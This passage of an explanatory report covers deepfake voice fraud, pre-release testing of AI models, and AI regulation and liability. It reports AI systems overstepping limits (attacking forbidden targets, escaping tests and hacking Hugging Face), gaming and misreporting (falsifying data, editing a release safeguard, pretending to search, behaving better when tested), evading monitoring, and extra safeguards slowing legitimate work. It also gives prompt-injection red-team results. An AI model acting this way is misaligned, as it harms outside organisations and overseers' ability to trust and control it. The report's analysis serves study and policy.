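Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a bank checks a million calls and 100 of them use a cloned voice. A detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine calls will raise 95 correct alarms and 49,995 false ones. Only roughly one in 500 of its alarms will be right.

In general, if *r* is the share of calls that are fake, *s* the share of fakes that the detector catches and *f* the share of genuine calls that it wrongly flags, then:

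share of alarms that are right = *rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

A stricter setting does not solve the problem. If 100 of every million calls were fake, a detector with the 24% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate that Miyachi and Uys report for video would raise 24 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. Only about 0.2% of the alarms would be correct, and the detector would miss about three-quarters of the fakes.

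The same detector becomes much more useful if the bank runs it only where fraud is more likely. Suppose one in 20 calls that demand an urgent transfer to a new account is fake. Half of the 95% detector's alarms would then be correct, which is enough to justify stopping the payment and asking questions. However, about one in 360 of the calls it passed as genuine would still be fake, which is too great a risk for a transfer of several million dollars without another check.

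### Making fakes harder to produce

Voice-cloning companies can require proof that the speaker agrees, for example by asking the customer to record a sentence the company has just chosen. A criminal with an old interview clip cannot easily do that. In 2025 the American product-testing organisation Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products and cloned a voice from publicly available audio with four of them. Several companies only asked users to tick a box confirming they had the right to use the voice.

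Better consent checks would affect some of the most convincing fakes, since listeners in Müller and Choong's test had the most trouble with commercial voices. But criminals can switch to open-weight voice models, where no company can check for consent. There are no published figures on how much fraud consent checks prevent.

Content labels are even less suited to stopping theft. A company can help newspapers and social networks identify a file by attaching a record of how it was made, or by embedding a hidden signal, called a watermark, in the sound or picture. But a fraudster can choose a tool that adds no label, and someone answering a phone has no way to see one. A missing label also doesn't prove that a recording is fake, because most genuine recordings don't have one either.

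### Stopping the payment

The most promising checks work no matter how good the fake is. Someone who receives a message or call asking for money can end the conversation and ring the supposed sender, which exposes even a perfect voice clone if the real person answers. The number must come from the company's own records or the family's contacts, because any number in the message may belong to the criminals. This check can still fail if criminals have taken over the real person's phone number, but the FBI received only 971 complaints about that method in 2025.

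Confirming payment instructions can save large sums, as a case in the FBI's report shows. In April 2025 a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to criminals after an email fraud. The FBI had already asked the receiving bank to freeze the account over an earlier theft, so the bank asked the city's bank whether the instructions were genuine. They were not, and the city's bank recalled the payment.

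Call-backs are common in business but much less so in private life. An accountant interviewed by Gallup lost her own money to a fake advertisement on social media, although at her workplace a second person calls to confirm the details before money is wired. Another woman, whose cat was missing, got a call from someone who seemed to be from the sheriff's department. The caller put her through to a supposed vet, who wanted over $780 for surgery. Her husband exposed the fraud by calling the city police, but she had already paid.

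A second approver helps only if that person checks independently. Suppose two employees would each miss 30% of fraudulent requests. Together they would miss about 9% if they investigated separately, but still 30% if the second trusted the first, as Fideuram's finance director trusted the chairman.

Delaying payments gives everyone more time to make these checks and weakens the urgency that many frauds depend on. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A one-day delay might well have saved Arup some of its money, since its employee made the transfers over about a week. But delays also hold up house purchases and wages, so banks cannot delay every payment.

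There seem to be no controlled tests of how much money call-backs, second approvers or delays save. The argument for them rests on how the frauds work and on individual incidents. It is still a stronger argument than the one for spotting fakes by ear, which has been tested with poor results.

Warning people who are already being defrauded may reduce their losses. In Operation Level Up, the FBI finds and contacts victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud. It reached 3,780 people in 2025, 78% of whom did not know they were being defrauded. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each. It stopped one person from selling her house to invest $500,000. The total is an estimate of what people would otherwise have sent, made without a comparison group, and some of them might have realised the truth without help.

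### Getting the money back

The FBI can also ask banks to freeze stolen money before criminals move it on. In 2025 it did this in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion in attempted theft, and banks froze $679 million, or 58%. This is the clearest measured result for any of these defences, but a typical victim's chances of recovering money are much worse. The cases account for less than 6% of all reported losses, and victims usually have to report the theft quickly for a freeze to work. In Gallup's survey, victims recovered nothing in two-thirds of scams.

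Freezes are also poorly suited to much AI-related fraud. About 74% of the AI-related losses in the FBI's data come from complaints that mention cryptocurrency. Once criminals have moved money into cryptocurrency wallets they control, there may be no bank that can freeze it.

Britain has gone further by requiring banks, since October 2024, to refund most people whom criminals trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks share the cost. The Payment Systems Regulator reported that victims got back 86% of the money lost in covered cases during the first three months. Refunds help victims a great deal, but they move the loss to the banks and leave the criminals with the money.

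The rule should also reduce fraud, because it gives the receiving bank a reason to close criminals' accounts, but the early evidence that it does so is weak. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reported that losses to this kind of fraud fell slightly in 2024 and rose again in the first half of 2025. The rule does not cover international payments or large companies, so a British firm that lost money in the way Arup's Hong Kong office did would have no right to a refund.

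## Which of these harms can testing before release catch?

Call-backs and payment delays are used after a criminal has a convincing fake voice or email. Developers can act earlier by testing a system before they decide to release it. This testing catches some kinds of failure well but would miss others even if developers had much more time.

### How developers vet a model

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a useful example because OpenAI published with it a detailed system card, a document that describes a model's tests and their results.

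Vetting starts with a list of threats, and developers are unlikely to test for a threat that isn't on it. Bengio and colleagues describe threat modelling, in which developers map out how a particular harm could come about. OpenAI's list is part of its Preparedness Framework, which sets levels of danger and requires stronger safeguards at higher levels. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

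Developers then run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Benchmarks make models easy to compare, but they become uninformative once every leading model scores near the top, or if the answers are in the training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that were not publicly known, and OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers.

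Red-teaming is more flexible because the attackers can change their approach when the model refuses. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or file to hijack an agent. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The results of such tests depend on who the attackers are, what instructions they receive and how many attempts they get. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a problem does not mean the risk is low.

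The AI Security Institute, an outside body, also tested Astra, using simulated cybersecurity exercises in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise, such as offering harmful code to an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

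Outside testers often have little time. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of Astra. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on an Anthropic model, Mowshowitz complains that the company gives outside testers only days while it releases a new model every month or two.

The developer may then release the system to a few customers first. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra went first to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT users due to get it within days. OpenAI kept the model's most advanced cyber abilities restricted for longer. Anthropic makes a more lasting distinction by offering the same model as two products, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations must apply for Mythos.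 Google also restricts its most cyber-capable version, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*.

The developer ultimately decides whether to launch, and Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone to check its judgment of acceptable risk before release. The decision usually involves weighing mixed test results. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning revealed misbehaviour less reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that Astra could sometimes evade monitoring when testers told it to. OpenAI still launched Astra because it respected restrictions better in most tests and the company had added more monitoring.

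### Which of the four harms does the Astra card cover?

Testing before release focuses most on unexpected capabilities, at least in cybersecurity. OpenAI tested what Astra could do with its safeguards off, tried to break the safeguards, and brought in outsiders to look for behaviour OpenAI had missed.

Tests before release cover misinformation more narrowly. OpenAI measured factual errors in conversations that users had flagged. It also took away the model's search tool and checked whether its answers disclosed this. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose it ten times as often as Astra. These tests measure the model's own mistakes, but not how often it repeats false stories that other people spread, which NewsGuard's audits measure.

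The card's sections on harmful requests, health, hallucinations and alignment cover requests to help commit fraud, but they contain no paired test for bias and no test of making deepfakes. Readers would learn little about voice cloning from a language model's card anyway, since criminals can clone voices with other companies' products.

Bias is easier to include in testing before release. Anthropic's June 2026 system card includes tests of political even-handedness and election integrity, as well as the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. Anthropic also tested whether people could use its agents to run influence campaigns. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the same subject among the contents of Anthropic's November card. But a model could score well on a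 standard bias test and still show the hiring bias that Karvonen and Marks found, which grew when they added realistic details about the employer.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Suppose a developer tests a model on *n* realistic conversations and sees no serious failure. If the true failure rate is *p* and the conversations are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make this result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

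| Tests with no failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes 3 million tests. A system that failed at that rate would still fail 1,000 times in a billion uses, and ChatGPT has more than a billion users every week.

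Apollo's tests show that a small sample can easily miss a rare problem. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had given Astra only 100 runs, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsified data.

Even a large test can miss serious failures. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra and found no case at its highest level of severity, which means misbehaviour as part of a broader plan. By the same formula, the rate on similar tasks could still be as high as one in 18,000. OpenAI also found 34 cases one level down, where a reasonable user would strongly object to what the agent did. In one, a safeguard blocked the release of unreviewed software, and Astra changed the safeguard to allow an exception.

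The formula also assumes that the tester recognises every failure. Developers use other models to grade most of these tests, and if a grading model detects only half of the failures, the developer needs twice as many tests with no detected failures for the same assurance.

Developers can run fewer tests if they choose the conversations carefully. Suppose a failure occurs only in conversations about doses of medicine, which make up 1% of use. Then 30,000 tests without a failure on such conversations give as much evidence as 3 million on a random sample. But the developer has to know where the failure is likely to occur, and the most worrying failures may be ones nobody has thought of.

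### Tests that don't resemble real use

More tests will not help if they measure the wrong things. Bengio and colleagues give three reasons for the evaluation gap between tests and real use: many benchmarks don't measure what they claim to, high scores don't guarantee good behaviour with real users, and testers cannot anticipate every way a system might fail.

*Safety Under Scaffolding*, a paper from March 2026, found that a model's measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same test. The paper also warns that testing a model by itself does not accurately measure the safety of an agent built on it. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, with errors such as endorsing a user's false belief or giving unsafe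 medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed. In another study, people got past a model's safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

Developers also choose many test questions because earlier models answered them badly, so the results, like OpenAI's hallucination figures, don't show how common a fault is in ordinary use.

One remedy is to test a new model on a random sample of real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took ChatGPT users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and cut each conversation off after a user message. The new model then wrote the next reply, and another model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. The researchers used the results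 to predict how the new model would behave in real use, and checked those predictions after its release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

When the rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual difficult prompts. It was worse at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one.

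The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product, which better engineering could reduce. Calculator hacking is also the method's best success, because the researchers' automated check would have found it before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared, if the method had been in use. The method could therefore discover a new fault but badly underestimate how common it would become.

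The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files and people who don't allow OpenAI to use their data. It also contained only what people had asked older models, so it could not include new uses that a more capable model would attract. Outsiders can run a weaker version of the test on public chats. Using WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, the researchers were right about 64% of the time when predicting which of two models would misbehave more.

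Some models can also tell a test from real use and may behave better in the test, which makes good results harder to trust.

### A product that changes after the test

Tests before release apply to one version of a system, but the developer can change it the next day. GPT-4o's flattery came from an update to a model already in use, and Grok's antisemitic posts followed a change to its instructions. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's time in ChatGPT than between one model and the next. Changes in the standing instructions and in what people asked may explain part of this.

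Astra's card shows how quickly a product can expand beyond what its original tests covered. On 29 September, 26 days after launch, OpenAI added an appendix on its always-on agents, Dots, which run on Astra. A week earlier, it had corrected some of Astra's health scores because it had set up the tests wrongly. Other companies also build products on Astra, with instructions that OpenAI did not write and may never see.

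A model's correct answers can become wrong after release as facts change, even if the product stays the same. Some of the outdated answers that Full Fact found would have been correct when the developer tested the model.

### When the harm is not visible in the answer

In some cases, testers could read every word a system produces and still not find the harm. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, using 1,331 reported incidents involving children. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC Repository and 47 from the AI Incident Database. For each incident, they recorded the harm to the child, the wider harm to society and the failure most directly involved. Two researchers coded most of the incidents independently, then settled their disagreements.

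| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people and organisations deployed or used the system | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's behaviour | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

Hallucination was the main failure in only 47 cases. The most common type, with 398 cases, was "violation of contextual norms", which means using a system in a way that breaks expectations about safety or age. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation made up a third of all incidents.

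Three of the cases show how testing can miss a harm. In 2023, pupils at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn ordinary photographs of girls in their class into nude images. The app worked as designed, so a test for malfunctions would have found nothing wrong. The girls had never used the app, so no protection for users could have helped them.

In the second case, a 14-year-old boy died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot from Character.AI. Jiao and colleagues point out that a conversation can become harmful without any single message breaking a rule. Developers have begun to test for this. For Astra, OpenAI simulated long conversations with users who showed signs of mental illness, emotional dependence or self-harm. But its score was the share of individual messages that followed its policies, so a conversation that gradually did harm through acceptable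 messages could still get a perfect score.

In the third case, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The detector's mistake was ordinary, but it became serious because nobody had to confirm the alarm before the police responded.

The study is weaker evidence against testing than its title suggests. It records only the most direct failure in each incident, not whether a test could have prevented it. For example, it classifies the case of Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, as a failure of context because the chatbot discussed unsuitable subjects with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. A *Washington Post* journalist discovered this by testing the chatbot, and the company could have run the same test before release. OpenAI now tests its models on six subjects with protections for users under 18 switched on.

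The classification of incidents is also uncertain. On a sample of 150 incidents, the researchers' agreement about the main failure was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They call their findings on failures provisional. The incidents also include robotaxis and TikTok's recommendations, so the shares may differ for generative AI alone. And because the cases come mostly from news reports, they would rarely include a child gradually becoming dependent on a chatbot.

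Even so, no test of a model's answers could reveal harms to society such as voters starting to dismiss real videos as fake, or many employers rejecting the same applicant because they use the same model.

### Sorting the known cases

The table sorts some of the cases from earlier sections by whether a test before release could have caught them.

| Could tests have caught it? | Case | Evidence for the placing | Strongest objection |
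|---|---|---|---|
| Warning seen but overruled | GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | Expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off | The warning was vague, and most other results were good |
| Foreseeable but not tested | Gemini's historical images, 2024 | A few requests for pictures of real historical groups would have revealed the fault | It seems obvious only now, among countless possible requests |
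| Foreseeable but not tested | o3's location-guessing, 2025 | OpenAI's launch material included an example of the skill | An older model could already do much of this |
| Foreseeable but not tested | Grok's antisemitic posts, 2025 | Grok had failed in a similar way two months earlier | xAI restored the old instructions by accident, so it had no planned release to test |
| Foreseeable but not tested | Grok's edited photographs, 2025–2026 | Software for undressing people in photographs had existed for years, and plain requests worked | xAI had chosen permissive rules and might have launched anyway |
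| Too rare or dependent on context | The Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | It involved hundreds of agents, impossible tasks and an accidental way to communicate | A later test of single agents brought out similar behaviour |
| Too rare or dependent on context | Claude's false police tip, 2026 | The model happened to meet a real police form on a random page | A tester could have used a mock form |
| Too rare or dependent on context | Delusions and suicides linked to long conversations | The outcome depends on the user's health and on weeks of messages | Developers could have simulated such conversations earlier |
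| Too rare or dependent on context | Patients who misuse good medical answers | Models did well alone, but people using them did not | A trial with volunteers would have shown this |
| Outside the developer's control | The Arup and Fideuram frauds | Criminals chose the tools, and staff did not call back | Makers of voice-cloning tools can test their own consent checks |
| Outside the developer's control | False stories planted for chatbots | A story invented after release cannot be in an earlier test | Developers can test how a system handles poor sources |

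Hindsight affects all of these classifications, because a failure looks much easier to predict once people know what to look for. It is fairer to judge each case by what the developer knew at the time. By that standard, the edited photographs are the most clearly foreseeable harm, because people had already abused older software in the same way. The Gemini failure was less clearly foreseeable, because Google had been trying to correct a known bias, and a tester checking for that bias would naturally have asked for pictures of doctors and engineers before German soldiers from 1943.

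OpenAI has not said how often its expert testers raise similar doubts, so it is hard to judge how much weight their warning about GPT-4o deserved. If they had been uneasy about five updates in a row and only one turned out badly, acting on every warning would have meant four unnecessary delays to prevent one bad release. That might still have been worthwhile, but the warning would have been much weaker evidence than it seems in retrospect.

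The Hugging Face break-in is the hardest case to classify. A normal test of one agent would not have shown what hundreds of them would do together. After the incident, OpenAI gave single agents some of the hardest tasks from the same benchmark and planted a second, forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55% of runs at maximum effort. Astra attacked none of the forbidden targets. Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore common on hard tasks and easy to measure, even if the scale of the break-in was not predictable.

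The invented court cases don't fit the table well. For years, developers have measured hallucination before release and launched their models anyway, because all useful chatbots hallucinate. If that counts as overruling a warning, nearly every chatbot belongs in the first group. The damage in court also depends on whether a lawyer checks the citations, which the developer cannot test in advance.

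The number of cases in each group means little, because these are cases that became famous or that somebody studied. A fault that a developer found and fixed before release would not be among them.

### What vetting has prevented or delayed

Astra is the best-documented recent example of tests that delayed a release. After early results suggested that the model might reach the Critical level, OpenAI held back parts of its development and release and spent several weeks strengthening protections. The company also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and did not restart one large training run until 28 August. Because those pauses followed an incident, they are evidence that OpenAI learned from a failure but don't show that its tests had caught one.

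The tests also let OpenAI check whether its changes worked. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated office work, Astra caused harm such as an unauthorised payment or a leak of private data in 3.4% of tests, compared with 18.8% for Sol. When OpenAI added instructions to ask the user before important actions, the rates fell to 3.0% for Astra and 8.0% for Sol, which showed that the instructions helped the older model much more.

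These comparisons probably overstate how much safer Astra is, because OpenAI designed some of its tests of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) to defeat earlier models. But some tests were new to Astra as well, including one that OpenAI built after training had finished to see whether a model would keep working around a warning or an access restriction. Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Astra did much better, but OpenAI still released it knowing that it would sometimes ignore a restriction.

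Vetting has changed other releases too, including the 2025 models that got extra safeguards against helping with biological weapons. But OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to fix security flaws.

Nobody knows how many attacks or accidents these measures prevented, because prevented attacks leave no record and no comparable group of people got the same model without safeguards. The records do show that vetting has delayed releases, restricted access and reduced some failures in tests, but also that it was applied too narrowly. OpenAI believes, from tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products would have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, but it had not required them for models still being tested. It now requires alignment tests before its own employees can use a new model of this kind.

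## What should be required before and after release?

OpenAI decided for itself which test results would delay GPT-6 Astra. Several laws now require developers to test and report on their models, but few let a government stop a release.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act is the broadest of these laws. Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The makers of the most powerful models must also test and secure them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

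Developers don't need a licence to launch such a model. Since 2 August 2026, however, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also ask a company to withdraw or recall a model (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). These powers help only if officials find a problem in time, and the unit that evaluates models had just 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

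The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. Before selling such a system, a company will have to examine its data for bias, manage its risks and make human oversight possible. These duties were due in August 2026, but legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI built into products such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), which also lists credit scoring as high-risk. The rules aimed most directly at bias are therefore not yet in force. The same amendment makes bias easier to measure by giving companies a wider legal basis for processing the personal data needed to detect it, such as job applicants' ethnicity.

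Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). They may not put a system on the EU market without adequate safeguards against such material (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*), so the ban can block the release of a product that edits photographs as freely as Grok did. But a day after the ban took effect, people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites, according to *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026).

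### Does the AI Act cover tests that go wrong?

The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that broke out of tests and hacked other organisations. Bloomberg reported that the investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission says it is still assessing the companies' answers to questions it sent in October. It sent the questions because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to the Euronews report described by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

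The companies may have a strong defence, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company puts a product on the market. He sees no consensus on how the Commission's powers apply before then. The Commission replies that the makers of advanced models must manage serious risks from the start of the main training run until the model is retired.

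The outcome matters beyond these two companies. If the exemption covers such tests, the Act will not apply to an agent that attacks a stranger's computers if the developer has not released the model. If it doesn't, regulators will gain a say in how developers run their laboratories. The argument for the exemption is weaker when a company already sells the model it tests.

### California, New York and China

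Since January 2026, California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a safety plan, to publish a risk report when they launch a new frontier model, and to tell the state about the most serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Its original version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but legislators dropped that ban when they brought the law closer to California's. As a result, neither state can use its law to block the release of a model it considers dangerous.

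China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Since August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. A Chinese technical standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions on subjects that include discrimination and political content. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions. China's system shows that a government can vet chatbots before launch. It also shows a danger of approval, because the authorities use the process to suppress political speech as well as to prevent harm.

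| Law | Main duty | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| EU, most powerful models | Test, reduce risks, report serious incidents | Yes, if the Commission intervenes |
| EU, high-risk uses | Check for bias and other risks before sale | Yes, but only from December 2027 |
| EU, nudification ban | Build in adequate safeguards | Yes |
| California | Publish safety plans, report the gravest incidents | No |
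| New York, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | No |
| China, public services | Pass a security assessment and register | Yes |

### Acting too early or too late

Legislators often have to act before anyone can measure a harm well, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

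The EU has faced both problems. Its threshold of 10²⁵ operations measures the computation used in training, but better prompts, tools and later training can make a model much more capable with little extra computation. The threshold has therefore become a weaker guide to danger than it seemed when legislators chose it. The EU's nudification ban came late. Pupils in Spain were using a nudification app on their classmates in 2023, more than two years before Grok made the same abuse available on a major social network.

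One partial solution is an "if-then" rule, which sets in advance what evidence will trigger what measure. For example, if a model can break into a well-defended network without help, its developer must restrict access to it. OpenAI's danger levels already work this way, but OpenAI wrote them and can change them. A law could fix the trigger and let an outside body judge whether a model has reached it. Governments can also allow for uncertainty by being stricter about irreversible decisions. Releasing a model for download is irreversible because a regulator cannot recall the copies that thousands of people have made, whereas it can lift an unnecessary delay after a month.

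### Approval before release

The best argument for approval comes from medicine. In 1960 a company applied for US approval of thalidomide, a sedative already sold in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better evidence of safety, and the drug never went on general sale in the US. In other countries, it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies. Requiring approval means a company must convince someone who doesn't profit from the launch that its product is safe. A regulator could also require trials with people, like the Oxford study of medical advice.

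But a chatbot is harder to approve than a medicine, because people use it for almost anything and its developer can change it overnight, whereas a medicine has a list of intended uses and its ingredients stay the same. A rule that covered only new models would have missed GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's antisemitic posts, but one that covered every change would also have delayed OpenAI's first repair to GPT-4o.

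Approval makes more sense for narrow uses with high stakes than for general chatbots, because nobody could list all the uses of a general chatbot to test. For a tool that ranks job applicants, a regulator can define a good result, test the tool with paired CVs and require a new test after each major update.

### Staged release and monitoring

Some failures are too rare to find in any practical test before release. The alternative is to release the system to a small group of users first and watch closely for failures. Suppose a new version of ChatGPT fails seriously once in a million conversations. If 1% of its 1.2 billion weekly users get the new version and have one conversation each, about 12 serious failures will occur in the first week, compared with about 1,200 if everyone gets it. Twelve cases may be enough to reveal the problem if somebody notices them.

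Sidhu and colleagues describe how developers look for such cases. Automatic filters check conversations as they happen, slower and more thorough programs examine the ones the filters flag, and other programs review stored records from time to time. Large numbers of alerts can overwhelm the staff who check them, and storing conversations creates a privacy risk. Some harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, develop too slowly for a short trial to detect.

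Staged release needs an outside body with the power to withdraw a product, because developers have commercial reasons to continue. OpenAI's small trial of the GPT-4o update encouraged the company to release it more widely. Even withdrawal has limits. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can tell a regulator it has fixed the fault or replaced the model. He suggests that regulators state in advance what they could demand, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company solves the problem.

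### Models that nobody can recall

Monitoring and withdrawal both fail when a developer releases a model's weights. The developer cannot see how people use their copies, and a regulator can order the official download removed but cannot recall the copies already on private computers. Checks before release therefore matter more for an open-weight model than for a chatbot that stays on a company's servers, and they should be harder to pass. Testers should assume that someone will remove the safety training and add tools, and should measure what the model can do after those changes.

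Open weights also have benefits. Small companies can run them cheaply, hospitals can keep patients' data on their own machines, and outside researchers can study how the models work, as Karvonen and Marks did to reduce hiring bias.

Whether to block an open release depends on what the model would let people do that they can't already do with available models. Blocking one more voice-cloning model would achieve little, because fraudsters can download others. The case for blocking is much stronger if a model would give criminals a new ability to attack well-defended networks, at least until software makers have had time to fix the flaws it can exploit. A regulator's judgement of what a model adds won't stay reliable for long, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

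### Liability and California's suit against OpenAI

Making companies pay for the harm they cause has a major advantage over approval because nobody has to predict the harm. The developer usually knows the most about its product's weaknesses, and the prospect of paying gives it a reason to look for them. Victims may also get compensation, which neither approval nor monitoring provides.

California is now testing this approach. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the claims rest on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. He says the company told his office it had lost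 control of agents more than 80 times during tests, then responded to his demands for records with little more than blog posts and redacted messages.

Much will depend on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. This may show that OpenAI was no worse than its competitors, but it also makes it harder to argue that nobody could have expected the problem. OpenAI also says it has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

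The fines Bonta is asking for, $2,500 per violation, might not change much on their own. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once, the total would be $200,000, though it could count violations in other ways and reach a far larger sum. A court order would matter more, and Bonta wants one that makes OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida sued first, in June, and its claims include negligence and strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, according to *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (PPC Land, 2026).

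No court has yet ruled in any of these cases on what a developer owes the public, and some gaps in liability will remain whatever the courts decide. A family may be unable to prove that a chatbot caused a suicide, a rejected applicant may never learn that software was biased, and the person most at fault in a deepfake fraud has usually disappeared.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, has some of the same gaps. It treats software as a product and lets injured people claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The woman who asked about ibuprofen might be able to claim if a wrong answer damaged her kidneys. But the directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses, so it would not help most victims of biased hiring or deepfake fraud. Gori also points out that a manufacturer can argue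 that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. Courts will have to decide whether that defence covers an agent that escapes from a test.

### Resilience

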